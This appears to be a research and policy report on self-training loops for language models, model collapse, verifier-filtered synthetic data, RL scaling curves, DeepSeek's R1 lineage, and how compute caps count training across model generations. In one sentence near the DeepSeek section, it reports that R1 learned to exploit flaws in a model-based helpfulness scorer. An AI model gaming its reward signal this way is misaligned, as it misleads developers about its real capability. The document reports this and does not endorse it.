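The loop works because a model trained on sums of up to 16 digits can usually add 17-digit numbers. Training on its answers to those sums then prepares it for 18-digit numbers. At each new length, p is already high before training on that length begins, so the loop never depends on rare successes. Most of the model's answers are also right, which makes filtering much easier.

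The filters were essential where accuracy was lower. The five models averaged 31% accuracy on 5-by-6-digit multiplication, but when at least four agreed on an answer, it was correct 93.3% of the time. Without a filter, errors in one round made the next round worse, and the model reached only 13.7% accuracy on 6-by-6-digit multiplication after seven rounds. In the mazes, agreement between models worked about as well as an exact check of the path.

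The model that had learned 16-digit sums would almost certainly never produce a correct 100-digit sum by repeated sampling. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the loop therefore added an ability. The ability is limited, though, because the model learned to apply the same procedure to longer numbers and did not have to discover a new one.

The loop relied heavily on its curriculum. The researchers started the model on two million correctly answered sums or five million solved mazes. A program then generated as many harder problems as they needed, and the number of digits or moves set the difficulty exactly. The researchers also chose how fast to increase the difficulty. Going straight from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 multiplication worked badly, so they lengthened one number at a time and had the model write out the intermediate steps.

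With a faster schedule, the model reached 10-by-10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41, but the researchers used the correct answers to decide which levels it was ready for. A developer without those answers would need another way to decide. Lee and colleagues also found that Meta's pre-trained Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, extended their addition skills faster than the small transformer did. Larger models may therefore need less careful steps, at least on tasks like this.

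Research mathematics and software engineering have no simple way to make a problem slightly harder, as adding a digit does in arithmetic. Absolute Zero, the loop that writes its own programming tasks, works around this by rewarding tasks that the model solves only some of the time. That reward measures how hard a task is for the current model, but not whether solving it will prepare the model for harder tasks.

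## Does model collapse stop the loop?

The loops described so far mostly train on a selection of the model's output. When each generation instead trains on all of the previous generation's output, the models tend to get worse. Researchers call this model collapse, and it seems to be an obstacle for any series of models trained this way.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) is the best-known account of model collapse, and it describes two stages. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, the remaining output becomes less varied until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

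### Why rare cases go first

Suppose a word appears once in a corpus of a million words. A model that learned every frequency perfectly would give it a probability of one in a million. If that model writes a new corpus of a million words, the word is missing 37% of the time. When it is missing, a next-generation model trained only on the new corpus gives it zero probability, and no later generation can bring it back.

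Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly this happens. By their formula, a word that appeared once in the original corpus has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. For a word that appeared ten times, the chance is 82%, and a word that appeared a hundred times is almost certain to survive. The time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it appeared.

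The shrinking of variety is easiest to see with numbers drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Each generation draws n numbers from the current curve, computes their mean and variance, and uses the result as the next curve. The variance σ² changes by a random factor each time:

σ²ₖ₊₁ = σ²ₖ × χ² / (n − 1)

Here χ² is a random quantity (chi-squared with n − 1 degrees of freedom) that averages exactly n − 1, so the factor averages exactly 1. No single step shrinks the variance on average, yet the variance still goes to zero, because the factors multiply. If they alternated between 1.5 and 0.5, they would average 1, but each pair would multiply the variance by 0.75. After 20 generations less than 6% of it would be left. In the Gaussian case, the logarithm of the factor averages about −1/(n − 1), so the typical standard deviation after k generations is

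σₖ ≈ σ₀ × e^(−k / (2(n − 1))).

Starting from a standard deviation of 1, this gives:

| Numbers drawn per generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.004 | Below 10⁻²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The mean also drifts, because each generation inherits the sampling error of the one before. Suresh and colleagues ran the process 25 times with 100 numbers per generation. The standard deviation fell toward zero in every run, while the means settled at different values.

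With a million samples per generation, this kind of collapse would take millions of generations, so sampling error alone would not collapse a loop of ten rounds. Language models can collapse much faster because developers often alter the distribution they sample from. Many use a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. For a Gaussian, a temperature of 0.3 multiplies the variance by 0.3 in every generation, however many samples the developer draws. After ten generations, the standard deviation is about 0.2% of its original value.

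### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested collapse on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, using wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

The fine-tuned model then wrote its own continuation of each 64-token block of the training text. These continuations formed an artificial dataset of the same size, which the team used to train the next generation, and so on. When the team kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. (The paper does not explain why the starting figure here is 20 rather than 34.) When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

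The samples look worse than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, but the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. The team generated the data with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations, so this was not faithful sampling. Penalising repeated phrases made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

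Two features of this experiment matter for self-distillation: nobody checked the quality of the generated text, and each new dataset replaced most or all of the previous one. The mathematical results assume that training uses only data from the latest generation, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) confirmed in an *Author Correction* to a formula.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when synthetic data are added to the original data instead of replacing them. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. In each generation, the latest model generated a new set of stories as large as the original, and the team trained a fresh student on the resulting data. The table gives the loss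 on held-out stories, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

| Model and sampling | First generation | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same model, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

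Under replacement, low-temperature sampling raised perplexity from 6 to about 19,000 (a loss of 9.85). With accumulation, the same sampling did no visible harm.

The accumulated datasets were also larger, so the team tested replacing the data with a purely synthetic set that grew at the same rate. The small GPT-2 model's loss still rose, to 2.18 by the fourth generation, so keeping the original stories helped. The slight improvement under accumulation is weaker evidence, because the fourth generation trained on four times as many stories as the first and may have benefited from longer training.

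Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line rule to noisy examples. Each generation labels the examples with its own rule plus fresh noise, and the next generation fits those labels. If the first generation has an error of 1, later generations have the following errors.

| Generation | Replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | Accumulated |
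|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | Infinite | Infinite | 1.64 |

Under replacement, every generation adds the full noise of its new data. Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data in generation i, so its noise enters the fitted rule with weight 1/i and the squared error with weight 1/i². Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, the squared error from this noise stays bounded however many generations are run.

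Bounded error can still make a model worse. When the team trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the generated faces gradually lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulated synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

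### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict the good news. They argue that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. Their main result also concerns linear regression. With plenty of data, the error is approximately

σ² d/n + s² c²,

where σ² is the noise, d the number of coefficients to learn, n the number of training examples, and s the synthetic share. The last quantity, c², measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the true one. More data shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second untouched, so the error stops falling at s²c².

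How much this matters depends on the share of synthetic data. When σ² and c² both equal 1, the floor is 0.25 if half the data is synthetic, and the ordinary error falls to that level at about four examples per coefficient. If 1% of the data is synthetic, the floor is 0.0001, and the ordinary error doesn't fall to that level until about 10,000 examples per coefficient. The result for 1% is correct, but the loss of accuracy is very small and appears only at the end of a very long run.

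The team also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories mixed with stories that another GPT-2 had written. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the gains from additional data. They expected an eventual plateau but did not show one in the mixed-data test. When they trained on synthetic stories only, larger models did better up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond 30 billion.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep the amount of real data fixed, add one synthetic batch per generation, and ask whether the error grows forever. Dohmatob and colleagues let the whole dataset grow with a fixed synthetic share of fixed quality, and ask whether the error falls to zero as it would with real data. Both results can hold, because an error can stay bounded and still never reach zero. The developer of a capped lineage needs each generation to beat its parent, even if an equal amount of new human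 data would have worked better, and neither paper makes quite that comparison.

Both papers also leave the synthetic data unfiltered. In the formula for strong collapse, the damage comes from c², the gap between the synthetic rule and the true one. Filtering out wrong answers can shrink that gap.

### What a verifier changes

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues argued for filtering in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024). They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices. Its best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate the model rated most likely was that accurate for only 19.2%. Sharpening would therefore have achieved nothing here, because the model needed outside help to identify its good answers.

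They also calculated how good that help has to be, for a task with two possible labels. Let w be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier accepts a right label, and ψ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Right labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering if

(1 − w) φ > w ψ, which is the same as w < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, the next model gets every label right below this threshold and every label wrong above it. A verifier that accepts 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones works as long as fewer than 90% of the generated labels are wrong. That margin is generous, but as with the ceiling on hard problems, a generator that is almost always wrong will exceed it. The sudden switch depends on having unlimited data and only two labels, so accuracy on real tasks should decline more gradually.

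In experiments on eigenvalues and on news summaries written by Llama 2, training on a model's unfiltered output produced a worse model than the original, even with more data. Training on imperfectly filtered output produced a better one. A stronger model was not always a better verifier, since Llama 3 was worse than Llama 2 at selecting from Llama 2's summaries.

### Where repeated verification leads

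One round of filtering can help even when many rounds would not. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated filtering in linear regression with a verifier that may be biased. The verifier uses its own estimate of the correct rule, called its knowledge centre. It accepts an example if the answer is close enough to what that estimate would give and rejects it otherwise, with no further feedback.

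In the first few rounds, filtering usually makes the new estimate more stable by removing erratic answers, but also shifts it in the direction of the verifier's bias. The model improves if the gain in stability outweighs the added bias, which is more likely when the starting model is poor, the verifier's bias is small and there are many synthetic examples. Over many rounds, the model converges on the knowledge centre, and the verifier's strictness affects only how fast this happens.

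In a simple example of verifier bias, the true value is 10, the model's estimate starts at 12, and the verifier's estimate is 9.5. Each round moves the model's estimate halfway towards the verifier's.

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 9.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 9.66 | 0.34 |
| Many | 9.50 | 0.50 |

The model performs best after two rounds and then gets worse, though it stays far better than it started. If the verifier had used 10.5 as the correct value instead, the model would have improved in every round and levelled off at the same distance from the truth. An error in the verifier can therefore cause either a plateau or a late decline. A developer without an answer key could not detect the decline from the verifier's acceptance rate, because that rate keeps rising as the model's output moves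 closer to the verifier's value.

Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour outside regression. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. With a verifier, its final digits looked about as sharp as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 originals, but without one they degenerated. The verifier needs information the model lacks, so the experiment is closer to learning from a teacher than to a model improving on its own. For a capped lineage, the teacher could be an old model from before the cap, and the lineage would then tend towards that model's judgement.

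A verifier based on a proof checker or the rules of a game has no such bias. Sheen and Zhou (2026) analysed this case in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, using a verifier that accepts any output within a distance δ of the true answer. The model's outputs scatter around its own estimate with standard deviation τ.

In the simplest case, a model estimates one number and is slightly off. Its outputs scatter around its estimate with standard deviation τ, and the verifier accepts those within δ of the truth. Because some outputs fall on the far side of the truth, the accepted set is nearly balanced around it. For small δ, the average of the accepted outputs retains only about δ²/(3τ²) of the original error. If δ is half of τ, the verifier accepts about 38% of outputs and the error falls to a twelfth. If δ is twice τ, it accepts 95%, and about three-quarters of the error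 remains. After three rounds, the strict verifier would leave less than a thousandth of the original error and the loose one nearly half. Sheen and Zhou prove more generally that, with strict enough checking, the starting error shrinks by a constant factor in every round, provided enough samples pass.

Their analysis implies that some randomness in the outputs helps, since a model that always gives nearly the same answer leaves the verifier little to choose from. When the model's error is large compared with this randomness, the verifier mostly accepts examples that the model already handled well, much as STaR and ReST-EM collected solutions to easy questions. The analysis also implies that stricter checking can increase the error. If the developer updates only some of the parameters, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do, the error first falls and then rises as the filter tightens,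 because too few samples get through.

### Narrowing is a different problem

Reinforcement learning on verified answers also reduces variety, and people sometimes call that collapse too. But this narrowing comes from selection, so it would happen even if each generation had unlimited data, which would eliminate collapse caused by sampling error.

Suppose a judge accepts one style of proof 90% of the time and another, equally valid style 80% of the time. With unlimited samples and perfect training, each round multiplies the ratio of the first style to the second by 90/80. If the two styles start out equally common, the first makes up 91% of the proofs after 20 rounds. Yi and colleagues cite an analysis by Ferbach and colleagues in which the model, in the limit, produces only the outputs with the highest possible reward, with average quality rising throughout.

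Variety falls in practice, even though an exact verifier would accept both styles equally and so should, in theory, preserve their proportions. Yue et al. and Chen et al. both saw pass@256 drop during reinforcement learning. Finite samples probably play a part, because a developer who keeps only a few correct solutions per problem will often miss the unusual ones, just as a small corpus misses rare words.

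*FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) addresses collapse by changing the training loss so that the model ignores any token to which it already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 90%. A model is unusually confident about text it wrote itself, so this mostly removes the influence of synthetic text. In their test, the latest model rewrote the entire dataset at each of six stages, and the team added one new batch of human text. Models trained with the new loss tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to fail. In a Gaussian version of the test, setting the threshold too low could make the variance grow without limit.

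This experiment used no rewards, so it doesn't show whether the method would prevent narrowing. The most direct remedy for narrowing is still to train only on problems the model has not yet solved, as Chen and colleagues did. Restarting each round from the original weights, as STaR and ReST-EM do, should also limit narrowing, because the losses then build up only through the training data.

### Which loops are at risk

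AlphaGo Zero shows that training on synthetic data does not necessarily cause collapse, even when new data replaces the old. It trained only on its own recent games, but the rules of Go determined who won each one, and that result was new information. Loops that check outputs with Lean, program tests or known answers have the same protection for the skills those checks cover. Their usual difficulties are a narrowing range of outputs and a shortage of solvable problems.

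Loops that judge their own output are more exposed to collapse. Selecting answers that agree with each other can filter out random mistakes but not shared ones, so the loop may drift towards the model's consistent errors. This may be why the self-training method of Sick and colleagues peaked after seven rounds, although the peak could have other causes.

Collapse is a more serious threat to a lineage of fresh students. Each student has to learn language and general knowledge from the beginning, and no verifier covers all of that. If the previous generation generates the entire training corpus, the conditions are the same as those in which Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw losses rise with every generation. The obvious solution is to keep the human text in the corpus, since it remains available under a compute cap.

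Accumulating data indefinitely would conflict with a cap, however. Pre-training the 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Adding an equal amount of synthetic text for the second generation would bring the run to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, already above the limit in MIRI's draft. The developer would have to fix the size of the dataset and decide how much of it should be synthetic. In support of this approach, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* describes a result by Bertrand and colleagues that training on the original data plus output from only the latest model avoids collapse, as long as the synthetic share is small.

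## Can many capped runs match one larger run?

A lineage that avoids collapse and improves in every generation may still end up weaker than a model from one larger training run. Ord argues that it might do much better. In his example, the loop starts from a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and uses long reasoning as the amplification. He thinks a language model might improve a great deal this way, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, with each round taking less time than a major pre-training run. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which only got better at Go, a language model might improve its general intelligence.

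Ord is very unsure that this would work. The gains might level off early, or each new model might need many more parameters than the last to learn what the amplified model could do. The rounds might also be too slow or too numerous, or the engineering might take years. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a later version of the essay, he adds that the method might work in mathematics and programming but not elsewhere. He also sees a reason for caution in the fact that no laboratory had visibly made it work for language models by then. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord saw no significant improvement from it, though he calls this evidence inconclusive.

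### What amplification is worth

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two uses of compute, counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of answering-time compute

Using ten times as much compute to answer a question would therefore help about as much as using five times as much for pre-training, since 10^0.7 is about 5. The exponent of 0.7 comes from a range of 0.5 to 1, which Ord takes from Jones's board-game experiments and a 2023 Epoch AI report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Jones's trade-off between search and training corresponds to an exponent of about 0.85.

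For example, Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much compute to answer. His formula gives 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The later version of the essay warns that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. The formula also covers only amplification, not how much of the gain a model keeps after distillation, and a lineage can build only on the part it keeps.

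### A toy series

The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the first round amplifies a model tenfold and distils the whole gain, so that it is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. Each later round then gains a fraction q of what the previous round gained. The total is

0.7 + 0.7q + 0.7q² + … = 0.7 / (1 − q).

| q | Gain after five rounds (orders of magnitude) | Gain after unlimited rounds | Equivalent single run, starting from 10²⁴ FLOP |
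|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10²⁵ |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 10³¹ |

At q = 0.5, the lineage ends up matching a run 25 times the size of the cap, and the first round provides half of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude. At q = 0.9, it ends up matching a run ten million times the cap, but takes 22 rounds to make nine-tenths of the gain on the same scale. The value of q therefore matters much more than the size of the first gain.

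Most round-by-round experiments on language models suggest a low q. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, for example, ReST-EM's second and third rounds each gained about 40% as much as the round before. The main exception is ProofOptimizer on university-level proofs, where the gains hardly shrank over three rounds. But these gains are measured in percentage points on a test, which don't convert directly into orders of magnitude of compute. Gains in points can also shrink simply because a fixed set of problems runs out of useful examples.

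The value of q also depends on what counts as a round. If a developer splits every round into ten smaller ones, a q of 0.5 becomes 0.93, although the lineage ends up with the same performance. A curve of performance against compute avoids this problem, and researchers have measured several for reinforcement learning.

### Does more post-training keep helping?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such curves. They describe the share of problems a model solves, R, after using compute C by

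R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the team's recommended recipe. With that value, a run reaches 90% of its total gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

The team's longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half, including the slowdown. This is good evidence that a single reinforcement learning run on a fixed set of problems levels off.

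Some choices can raise the ceiling, however. Switching one calculation in the model's final layer to a more precise number format raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Using a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also raised it, and that model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Most other choices mainly affected how fast a run approached its ceiling. The curves assume fixed training data, and the team scaled up by making more passes over about 53,000 mathematics problems. A loop that supplied harder problems in each generation might level off later.

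Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) instead fitted curves without a ceiling in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that each tenfold increase in compute cut the error rate by a roughly constant fraction. Reusing problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but reusing them 100 times led to overfitting. The models improved mostly at mathematics. Scores on programming and science tests barely changed, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

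Another common formula adds a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a lineage follows it and every round uses the same amount of compute. Rounds 2 to 10 would then add as many points in total as rounds 11 to 100. The score would have no fixed limit, but each further gain of that size would take ten times as many runs as the one before. Every run could stay under the cap, but the developer would save no compute compared with one long run of reinforcement learning.

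The early part of a run does not show which formula applies. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, one that levels off and one that gains a fixed amount per tenfold increase in compute. Both fitted very well. They then extended the runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the fixed-gain curve, while the run on mathematics and programming flattened out. A regulator or developer watching the early rounds of a lineage could find it just as hard to tell whether it was about to stop improving.

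The mathematics run also changed the share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts. That share rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task the original model rarely solved, but fell on the 2024 AIME exam. A second round would therefore have had more to learn from in planning and less in competition mathematics.

### How pre-training limits the later gains

Under a per-run cap, a developer can add more rounds of post-training but cannot start them from a model with more pre-training, unless an older one is available. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They pre-trained language models of 20 to 680 million parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles with known solutions. They tried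 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

Models that predicted human moves better after pre-training also scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two rose with more reinforcement learning, reaching 0.99, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Models trained on more games also improved faster. Extra reinforcement learning therefore did not remove the effect of weak pre-training.

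From these results, Shen and colleagues estimated that the best split of a fixed amount of compute gives reinforcement learning about 20% of the total for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. If a developer has 10²⁵ FLOP but can put only 10²⁴ into pre-training, using the rest for reinforcement learning would make its share 90%. The best share rises with the total compute, so it might be well above 28% at this scale, but a capped lineage would probably still use its compute inefficiently.

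Repeated sampling makes a loop's dependence on pre-training more serious. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the chess models' first attempts but did little to raise the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle in 16 attempts. More pre-training often raised that chance more. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

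Chess puzzles are a narrow test, and the experiments used at most about a thousandth of the compute allowed by a 10²⁴ cap. But the same pattern appeared in a billion-parameter language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Longer pre-training again led to higher scores and faster improvement under reinforcement learning.

### The size limit

A cap on training compute also limits the size of a fresh student. A common guideline for making the best use of a fixed amount of training compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters then takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Setting this equal to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP gives N = 9.1 × 10¹⁰, or 91 billion parameters, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. This assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The limit is the same for every generation. A run with ten times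 the compute would allow 290 billion parameters.

A model stays the same size when its weights carry over from one run to the next. But if the law counted each run separately, a developer could train a 290-billion-parameter model over ten consecutive runs, each starting from the previous run's weights. The size limit would then disappear, even without self-distillation.

The limit is also flexible for fresh students. A developer could train 183 billion parameters on 0.9 trillion tokens with the same 10²⁴ FLOP, though less efficiently. A mixture-of-experts model can also have far more total parameters for the same compute.

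Size matters because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, a model with too few parameters cannot represent all the patterns in language. A very large model will also do poorly if it has seen too little text. The usual formula for a language model's loss has a separate term for each problem:

loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. Better data can act like a larger D, but it doesn't change the term that depends on N.

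To roughly estimate the benefit of better data, suppose α and β are both one-third. The two terms are then equal when the developer divides compute optimally, so perfect data would remove half of the avoidable loss. That loss falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so halving it with a larger run takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much compute. In this example, no improvement in data could make a 91-billion-parameter model better than the best model from a run of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each token were as useful for training as eight ordinary ones, the gain would equal that from about 5.6 times as much compute.

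A developer with better data could also use fewer tokens and a larger model. If each token were worth eight ordinary ones, the best model size under the cap would be about 260 billion parameters, and the developer would get the full benefit of eight times as much compute. Better data can therefore raise the limit on model size, provided each generation trains a new student of a different size. But the formula describes how well a model predicts ordinary text. A loop's best data usually covers only tasks its verifier can check, so each token may be worth many ordinary ones for mathematics and almost none for the rest of language. None of the experiments described so far measures how this value changes between generations.

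Post-training research gives mixed evidence on how much the size limit would hurt. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size for reinforcement learning grows as a power of the training compute. A lineage that kept adding compute would then increasingly need a larger model than the cap allows. But Tan and colleagues found that learning speed improved more slowly with model size above 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, their 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one because it could take more training steps. If the slowdown holds more widely, a 91-billion-parameter model may already have most of the learning speed that size can provide.

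### DeepSeek's line of models

Ord mentions reports that OpenAI trained its o3 model on data from many runs of o1, the model before it. DeepSeek has published more about how one of its models helped to train the next. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describe the main steps.

1. DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. It is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion per token.
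2. Reinforcement learning on V3-Base, with rules to check the answers, produced R1-Zero. It reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages.
3. DeepSeek cleaned up some of R1-Zero's output, combined it with other data, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result. A second phase of reinforcement learning followed.
4. The model from step 3 supplied about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added 200,000 samples from V3's post-training and fine-tuned V3-Base on all of them as part of making R1.

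R1-Zero and the model from step 3 each helped train a successor, so this is a real lineage. By Epoch AI's account, both successors restarted from V3-Base, much as each round of STaR returns to the original weights. DeepSeek also had a goal besides greater ability, which was to make the reasoning readable. The main gain in reasoning came in the single step from V3-Base to R1-Zero, so the lineage provides little evidence about how gains would shrink over many generations.

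Estimates of the compute used for the reinforcement learning differ by a factor of about five. Epoch AI estimated 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20% of V3's pre-training according to its later article *How far can reasoning models scale*. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75%, based on 100,000 hours of chip time. The hours come from DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports that training R1-Zero took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours. The last column below converts chip time into FLOP, assuming that every stage used the chips as efficiently as V3's pre-training did.

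| Stage | H800 hours | Share of V3's pre-training hours | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2.66 million | 100% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.8% | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 0.2% | 6 × 10²¹ |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% | 5 × 10²² |

The lower share is much more plausible. To perform 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP in the reported time, each chip would have needed to do about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is more than the maximum of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ that Epoch AI gives for the H800. Epoch AI had to guess that DeepSeek used 1,024 questions per training step and 64 answers per question, and named the number of questions as the largest source of uncertainty. Based on DeepSeek's published hours, all the post-training from V3-Base to R1 comes to about 5.5% of V3's pre-training.

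DeepSeek used much less compute to pass the reasoning on than to find it. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 samples in step 4 contained 6.4 billion tokens, which DeepSeek trained on twice. By the usual rule, this fine-tuning took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft and about a fortieth of the compute used for R1-Zero.

DeepSeek's progress also had causes unrelated to self-distillation. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much training compute as V3 but performed much worse. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to V3's architecture, including a more efficient way to refer back to earlier text, and suspects that DeepSeek's data was better too. It considers building a good base model most of the work behind R1, because reinforcement learning gets more useful feedback when the model's first attempts succeed more often. When DeepSeek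 scored helpfulness with a model instead of fixed rules, R1 learned to exploit the scoring model's flaws, which could hurt its performance on complex reasoning.

GPT-5 is another example of progress with less training compute. Its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned to scale post-training well. A better post-training method can make up for a smaller run, but a developer without a cap can use the same method on a larger one.

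Under the cap in MIRI's draft, a model with as many active parameters as V3 could train on only about 4.5 trillion tokens, compared with V3's 14.8 trillion. If the pattern that Shen and colleagues found holds at this scale, such a model would start reinforcement learning at a lower level of performance and improve more slowly.

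## How do laws and draft treaties count compute across generations?

A lineage of models can use several times as much compute as a cap allows, even if each model stays below it. Whether the developer breaks the law depends on which compute counts toward each model's total. A full count could include the compute used to train the weights the model started from, to generate its training data, and even to train the model that generated the data. Existing laws and proposals differ on which of these to include.

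### One lineage, built two ways

Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. In each round, the current model writes 1 trillion tokens of attempts, and a verifier keeps 0.1 trillion. The developer then either continues training the same weights on the kept tokens or trains a new model from scratch on the kept tokens plus the original 6 trillion.

| FLOP | Carried-over weights | Fresh students |
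|---|---|---|
| Training the first model | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Generating attempts, per round | 4 × 10²² | 4 × 10²² |
| Training the next generation, per round | 1.2 × 10²² | 7.3 × 10²³ |
| Everything used after five rounds | 9.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |

If each round continues from the previous round's weights, the lineage's total compute passes 10²⁴ FLOP in the sixth round. The total passes that threshold in the first round if each round trains a new student from scratch, and it reaches 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the fifth. Yet each of those students takes only 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP to make, including the compute used to generate the attempts it learns from.

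The comparisons below apply MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ to every counting method. The European and Californian thresholds are ten and a hundred times higher, but their counting methods don't depend on the threshold.

### What the European Commission counts

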